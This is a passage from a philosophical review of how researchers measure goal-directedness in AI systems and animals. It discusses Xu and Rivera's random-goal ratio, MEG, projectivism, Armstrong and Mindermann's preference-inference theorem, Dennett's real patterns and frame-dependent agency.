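Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid triviality in a third way. Instead of asking whether a policy is the best one for some goal, they ask how often it turns up as a good policy when one picks goals at random. Goals here are *reward functions*, which give numbers to the states a system passes through or the steps between them. The score is the ratio

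*P*(policy | random goal) / *P*(policy | random policy).

The numerator is the chance of getting the policy by choosing a reward function at random and then finding a nearly optimal policy for it. The denominator is the chance of getting it by picking a policy at random. Suppose there are 1,000 possible policies and each reward function has one best policy. A policy that is best for one in 100 reward functions scores 0.01/0.001, or 10. A twitching policy that is best for only one in 100,000 scores just 0.01, even though it too maximises some reward function.

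Nobody can list all the policies of a realistic system, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier, a program that estimates the probability that a given policy came from a random goal rather than from a random choice of policy. If the two sources are equally common and the classifier estimates a probability of 0.9 that the policy came from a random goal, the score is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Xu and Rivera also consider *sparse* reward functions, which give significant rewards in only a few places, because a system usually has to plan further ahead to do well on them.

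One test of the idea used 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four possible actions. Half were paired with an optimal policy and the other half with a random one. For a classifier telling the two kinds of policy apart, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies it rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and could reach more states. This fits the idea that keeping one's options open is useful for many goals. But staying put may also be the best available way to pursue a goal, as when a cat crouches at a mousehole.

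Xu and Rivera also experimented with LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies to predict every word or word-fragment in solutions to maths problems, and others to predict only one or ten chosen at random from each text. A classifier could tell these copies apart, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. This is much weaker evidence about goals. It shows that different kinds of training leave different traces, but the copies trained on fewer fragments need not have been better at pursuing anything. The classifier also used the models' internal activity, so this version isn't purely behavioural.

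### What the measures need besides behaviour

All these measures can use a record of what a system does, but none can be calculated from that record alone.

| Measure | What it compares the goal or performance with | What it needs besides the system's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Mechanical explanations | Lists of possible goals and mechanisms, and a prior weight for each |
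| MacDermott and colleagues | Random guessing | A causal model or a chance to try other policies in the same environment, and a choice of what the goal may be about |
| Everitt and colleagues | Random actions and full use of abilities | A known goal and an estimate of the system's abilities |
| Xu and Rivera | Randomly chosen policies | A way of picking goals at random, and usually a trained classifier |

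Because the comparisons differ, the same behaviour can get very different scores. The mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time has a MEG of 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. If its sense of smell allows it to do no better, its goal-directedness relative to its abilities is 1. If it could have succeeded 95 per cent of the time, that score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.95 − 0.5), or 0.67. On Orseau and colleagues' approach, the mouse may be a borderline case like the thermostat, since "go towards the smell" is about as simple as "get the cheese". These results are compatible because MEG measures whether the mouse's success is an accident, the second measure is of how well it uses its abilities, and Orseau and colleagues' approach tests whether a goal explains its behaviour better than a mechanism does.

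The measures also depend on researchers thinking of the right goals to test. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a system can get a misleadingly low score if it is directed towards a goal the researchers didn't consider. A system can also get a misleadingly high score for a goal it doesn't have. In its training mazes, the program that headed for the green lamp would get the same MEG score for reaching the exit as for reaching the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers might separate real goals from accidental ones by intervening in the environment and seeing which goal still predicts the system's behaviour.

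## Is goal-directedness a fact about a system or an observer's reading?

To measure an AI system's goal-directedness, a researcher has to supply something besides the system's behaviour, such as a list of possible goals or a choice of variables. The score may therefore depend on the researcher as much as on the system. Some philosophers go further and suggest that we read goals into nature. If they are right, goal-directedness could not be defined by behaviour, because behaviour would only prompt us to see it.

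### Do goal-directed processes have anything in common?

Mayr and Nagel disagreed about what goal-directedness is, but both assumed they knew which processes had it, apart from a few problem cases. Okasha points out that they were assuming that goal-directed processes form a *natural kind*, a class whose members share some real property. Samples of gold form a natural kind because they have the same atomic structure, while things that remind people of their grandmothers presumably don't form one.

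Okasha gives three reasons for doubt. One is that most biologists talk about functions all the time but seldom use the term "goal-directed", which is common only in neuroscience and psychology. Okasha admits that this doesn't prove much, since people can attribute goals without using the word.

Another reason is the variety of the cases, which include embryonic development, the control of body temperature, foraging, writing an article and the running of an engine. A tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a limb and a salmon finds its home stream in quite different ways. Okasha says that understanding one of these processes does not help us understand the others. This is a good reason to doubt that they share a mechanism, but Okasha's claim may be slightly too strong. Knowing how machines overcorrect, for example, led Wiener and Rosenblueth to an explanation of purpose tremor. A class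 can also be useful in science when its members work differently. Falcons, spiders and pike catch prey by different means, yet ecologists can use similar equations to describe how predators affect prey numbers.

Okasha's last reason comes from psychology. Many experiments suggest that from an early age people tend to see purpose where there is none and prefer explanations by purpose to mechanical ones. This bias may affect scientists and philosophers too.

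These doubts suggest *projectivism*, the view that the processes we call goal-directed have in common only the reaction they produce in us. An animal's behaviour looks like a person's attempt to do something, and a process inside its body looks designed for a purpose. Some projectivists would remove goals from science, while others would keep them as a useful fiction. Okasha thinks we should accept projectivism unless goal-directed processes turn out to share an internal feature, most plausibly a representation of the goal.

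Our bias towards seeing goals in things is a reason to check our judgements, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. People sometimes see faces in clouds, but they also see real faces. To check whether a boulder is rolling downhill in order to hit a hiker, we can see whether it turns when the hiker steps aside. The boulder won't turn to follow the hiker, whereas a falcon will turn to follow its prey, and this difference doesn't depend on how strongly either of them reminds us of a person.

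Projectivism also seems to need some real goals, since a process can remind us of people aiming at things only if people do aim at things. The ethologist David McFarland avoided this by claiming that not even human behaviour is goal-directed. He called our belief that we pursue goals a delusion programmed into us by natural selection. According to Okasha, McFarland seems to have thought this because he couldn't see how to reconcile beliefs and desires with neuroscience.

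### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard also conclude that goal-directedness is not objective, but they start from attempts to measure it. Several of their examples are variations on the mouse example that MacDermott and colleagues used to explain MEG, their measure of how much better than chance a supposed goal predicts behaviour.

In one variation, there is no cheese in the grid. No route is better than any other, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as possible. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, without some qualification, the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. In another variation, a stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so it too does as well as possible. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

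MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. If every policy achieves the same utility, the most random policy that achieves it chooses actions uniformly at random. The supposed goal therefore predicts the system's behaviour only as well as guessing does, so the score is 0. This result applies to the mouse without cheese, and Rajcic and Søgaard allow that it may apply to the stone.

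They are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse's choices do affect which path it takes. The theorem as stated applies only if the mouse's choices have no effect on anything the utility depends on, but the proof requires only that every policy achieves the same utility. Every path here ends in the hole, so the score is 0 in this case too. It could be positive if the utility depended on how long the mouse survived, but then the supposed goal would be survival, which the mouse can affect.

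Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest possible score in a grid without cheese, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed. This is true but harmless, because the score there doesn't measure anything about the behaviour, just as full marks of zero on an exam with no questions don't measure what a candidate knows.

The missing cheese does reveal nearly the opposite weakness. MEG would give 0 to a mouse that searches hard for cheese that isn't there, the same score as a mouse with no interest in cheese. This is the problem of unreached goals again. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score can reflect a lack of evidence rather than a lack of goals, and an experimenter could get more evidence by putting cheese in the grid.

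Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that a measure that takes ability into account, such as Everitt and colleagues' measure, could help with the stone and the black hole. But in all three examples, a system using its full abilities would do no better than one acting at random, so the measure's formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard's next example is harder to deal with. Two mice are in a grid with cheese at one end. Neither knows its own position, but each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they move at the same time. MEG requires a causal diagram without loops, but here each mouse's decision affects the other's.

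The mice may also be competing. If mouse B sees mouse A walk away from the smell, A may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and B's best move depends on which. To find out, B has to consider what A expects B to think, and so on. Game theorists have methods for finding stable combinations of strategies, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

The loop comes partly from how the example is set up. If both mice decide at the same moment, neither can respond to the other's decision. If they decide repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did last time, and a diagram with separate variables for each moment has no loop. A researcher interested only in mouse A could also treat B's way of responding as part of A's environment, like the wind that sometimes pushes an agent towards a cliff. A's score might then change with a different rival, and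 this method would be less suitable if B knew A's whole strategy in advance.

The example shows that MEG would be difficult to apply to AI agents that work in teams, but a quantity can exist even if it is hard to calculate. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves write that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence", and blame the modelling framework.

### Can a probe find a goal in a network's weights?

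Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to separate two groups of points that a straight boundary could divide, but the groups' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained probes, which are programs that try to tell from a network's weights which task it learned. Neither linear probes nor more flexible ones did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

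This is weak evidence about agents. The networks sorted points, and their outputs had no effect on their next inputs. Butlin denied that AlexNet had a goal for the same reason. If the small networks had no goals either, that would explain why a probe failed to find any.

The experiment may not even show that the weights lack information about the task. Swapping two units in the same internal layer of a network, along with their connections, changes the order of its list of weights but not its behaviour. A probe that takes the weights in order may miss what the two versions have in common. It might be much easier to identify the task by giving each network some points from both tasks and checking which task's points it sorts correctly. Arghal and colleagues had more success with probes on a language model, but those probes used the model's activity instead of its weights.

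Rajcic and Søgaard use two further examples to argue that a system's goal need not be entirely inside it. A mouse might learn to look for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow, and an astronaut flying to the Evening Star is flying to Venus whether or not she knows it. Their conclusion seems right, but it doesn't make the goal depend on an observer. The astronaut's destination depends on where the Evening Star is, and it would be Venus even if nobody knew that the Evening Star is Venus.

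Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. They cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found neurons that track how far a mouse has progressed through a task. If the argument is right, there is good reason not to search only for explicit representations of goals. But progress is always progress towards something, so the finding doesn't suggest that the mice had no goals.

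### What does a measure of fit tell us?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness records only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They think we are bound to find intentional behaviour if we probe for it. They propose instead to simulate many agents interacting and watch for signs such as persistence, without trying to identify goals.

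These measures can give negative results. Orseau and colleagues' method didn't class the circling triangle as an agent, and MEG is 0 for a mouse that always turns right, at least if the supposed goal is cheese. Simulation also requires an observer to choose a goal, because the observer can't call an agent persistent without saying what it persists in doing.

A measurement can depend on a model without being subjective. How well a shoe fits depends on the shoe as well as the foot, but looking at a size 38 shoe differently won't make it fit a size 44 foot, and knowing which shoes fit tells us a good deal about the foot. Similarly, a researcher chooses to measure a mouse's MEG with respect to cheese, but the score then depends on what the mouse does, not on who calculates it.

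Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating the measures as tools that rest on simplifying assumptions, and mainly ask researchers to state those assumptions. This is good advice, and researchers can follow it without denying that the measures provide information about the system.

### Seeking cheese or failing to avoid it?

A theorem about inferring preferences raises a different worry, because it applies even to an observer who knows everything about a system's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI system that tries to learn what a person wants by watching what they do. They assume that the system already knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation.

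It then has to divide the policy into two parts. One is a reward function *R*, which describes what the person wants. The other is a *planner* *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A division fits the observed policy *π* if

*p*(*R*) = *π*.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy *π* and any reward function, there is a planner that produces *π* when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce *π*.

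For example, suppose a mouse always goes to the end of a corridor that has the cheese. Let *R* be 1 for that end and 0 for the other. At least three accounts predict the same behaviour:

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese (*R*) | Takes the option with the highest value, 1 | To the cheese |
| To avoid cheese (−*R*) | Takes the option with the lowest value, −1 | To the cheese |
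| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule, "go towards the smell" | To the cheese |

More experiments on behaviour won't distinguish between these accounts. A mouse that wanted cheese and always took the best action for getting it would respond to any experimental change in the same way as a mouse that wanted to avoid cheese and always took the worst action for avoiding it.

MEG can't separate the first two accounts either, because it gives maximisers and minimisers the same score. Adding a minus sign to the score when a system does worse than chance amounts to assuming that a system with a goal tends to promote it. This assumption is sensible, but the mouse's behaviour can't confirm it.

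Simplicity does not favour the sensible account over the strange ones, because the strange ones are at most slightly more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the simplest account of a person takes 1,000 bits, and running its planner on its reward function takes 20 more. Then 1,020 bits are enough to specify the policy. Adding, say, 20 bits for "ignore the reward and do this" gives an account that treats the person as following a fixed rule, and it is at most 1,040 bits long. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward function might add a few bits to any account.

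Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the sensible account of a human being is much longer than the shortest one, because it would have to specify the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The rest of their argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol.

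The fixed-rule account may be weaker evidence than it seems that goal-directedness is a matter of interpretation. If the shortest way to write the rule is "find the best route to the cheese and take it", then the rule contains a goal, even if we don't call it one. We can redescribe physics in the same way. We normally explain a planet's orbit by gravity and the planet's starting position, but we could also say that the only law is "planets do what this program prints" and have the program calculate gravity. The second description is hardly longer, yet nobody concludes that gravity is a matter of interpretation.

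This reply doesn't help with the reversed account. For a simple machine, however, there may be nothing to decide between the two accounts. A route-finding program can give each route a penalty and choose the lowest, or give it a value equal to minus the penalty and choose the highest, and the procedure is the same. In defining goal-directedness, we can therefore stipulate that a system's goal is what its behaviour promotes, without claiming to have discovered this by observation.

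With people the difference matters more, because they are partly irrational. A smoker who says he wants to quit but keeps smoking may want to be healthy and lack self-control, or he may prefer smoking and be saying what his family wants to hear. An AI system that chose the wrong account could help him do the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree in such judgements. They infer that we share *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't have learned these from observation alone.

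The theorem is therefore a serious problem for inferring a person's real preferences from behaviour. It is less of a problem for the claim that a falcon's flight is directed towards a pigeon, because on every account that fits the flight, the falcon turns when the pigeon turns.

### Patterns that are there to be found

Rajcic and Søgaard think that anyone who justifies talk of goals by its usefulness in prediction, as Dennett does, must give up the idea of measuring goals objectively. But Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern can be real even if one can see it only from a certain standpoint.

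His simplest example is a rectangle of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars. A printer then changes some of the dots at random. Listing every dot always takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the bars might take 60 bits and specifying the wrong dots about 10 bits each, so 150 bits are enough. As more dots change, the saving shrinks, until the bars can no longer be made out.

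On Dennett's view, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Creatures with different eyes might miss the bars, but the bars would still be there. An observer's senses and interests affect which patterns they notice, but can't make random dots compressible.

A second example, which brings in goals, is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and is off otherwise. Nothing in this world is hidden, and the rule determines everything that happens. Yet someone could build a computer out of these cells, on a grid of around ten trillion, and have it play chess against itself.

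Someone who knew the state of every cell could predict the next chess move by applying the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps. If they realised that the cells were running a chess program, they could instead predict the move by looking for a good one. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine. But it takes far less work, and it succeeds because of how the cells are arranged.

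This is a good answer to the simplest form of projectivism, on which the pattern exists only in the observer's mind. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on them. Okasha uses the phrase "real pattern" for organisms whose traits serve a single overall end, and he describes cases where the pattern partly breaks down. In some male fruit flies, genes on the X chromosome disrupt sperm production so that no sperm carry a Y chromosome. The males make far fewer viable sperm as a result, but the X chromosome benefits. A biologist who assumed that everything about the fly served its reproduction would get this wrong, which could hardly happen if we had merely projected the goal onto the fly.

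A system can have a pattern without having a goal, though. A stone's fall is easy to compress, but the short description is a law of physics and mentions no goal. Dennett's test needs a comparison, such as Orseau and colleagues' between agents and devices, to show that a goal adds anything. The test also leaves out how a pattern is produced. The sealed box that looks up its responses in a stored table produces the same pattern as a thermostat, so on this test the two are equally goal-directed. Dennett would probably accept this, since he shows that a quite different process can also produce the black bars and says it can be reasonable to ignore the difference.

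He also accepts that two patterns in the same data may be equally real. Suppose Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both predict her behaviour well, but they sometimes disagree, for instance about whether she will order steak or lobster. Each is right some of those times and treats their own wrong predictions as noise. Dennett thinks that in some cases no further fact would show that only one theory describes Ella's real beliefs.

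The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared such rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett objects that Brown and Jones make different predictions, whereas switching between the two scales never changes a prediction. An observer may then choose between their theories, preferring a simple one with more errors or a complicated one with fewer. But the observer can choose only among theories that predict well, so although two descriptions might fit Ella, not just any description would.

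### Relative or arbitrary?

David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can attribute agency, which includes having a goal, only relative to a *reference frame*. A frame consists of four choices:

- *A boundary between the system and its surroundings.* When a person feels their way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the environment.
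- *A set of causal variables.* These determine whether the system is the source of its actions. A bird that flaps its wings seems to be, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not.
- *A principle for identifying meaningful goals.* Without one, a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock.
- *A standard for what counts as adapting.* A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but the rule it follows stays the same. Whether it adapts depends on which of these we mean.

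Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their argument supports only the weaker conclusion that agency is relative. A passenger walking forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Both speeds are facts, though neither is the one true speed, and anyone who knows one of them and the speed of the train can work out the other. The choice of frame needn't be arbitrary either. It makes sense to use the speed relative to the train to work out whether the passenger will reach the dining car before it closes.

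The choice of frame isn't arbitrary if there are reasons to prefer some frames to others, although there may still be more than one good frame. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing frames are defensible, but mention predictive or explanatory power as a possibility. That principle would exclude the rock's supposed goal, since nobody can use it to predict anything they couldn't already predict from physics.

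Frame-dependence is less well worked out for goal-directedness than for speed. Physicists have exact rules for converting speeds from one frame to another, but nobody can yet take a torpedo's goal in one frame and calculate its goal in another. Abel and colleagues say that they haven't yet defined agent reference frames mathematically or proved that agency depends on them.

Physicists can also point to facts that are the same in every frame of reference, such as whether two trains collide. Goal-directedness may involve similar facts. Two observers may disagree about whether the system is the torpedo alone or the torpedo and the sound it follows, and about whether the torpedo is pursuing the ship or the loudest noise. They can still agree that the torpedo would have turned if someone had towed a noisy decoy past it.
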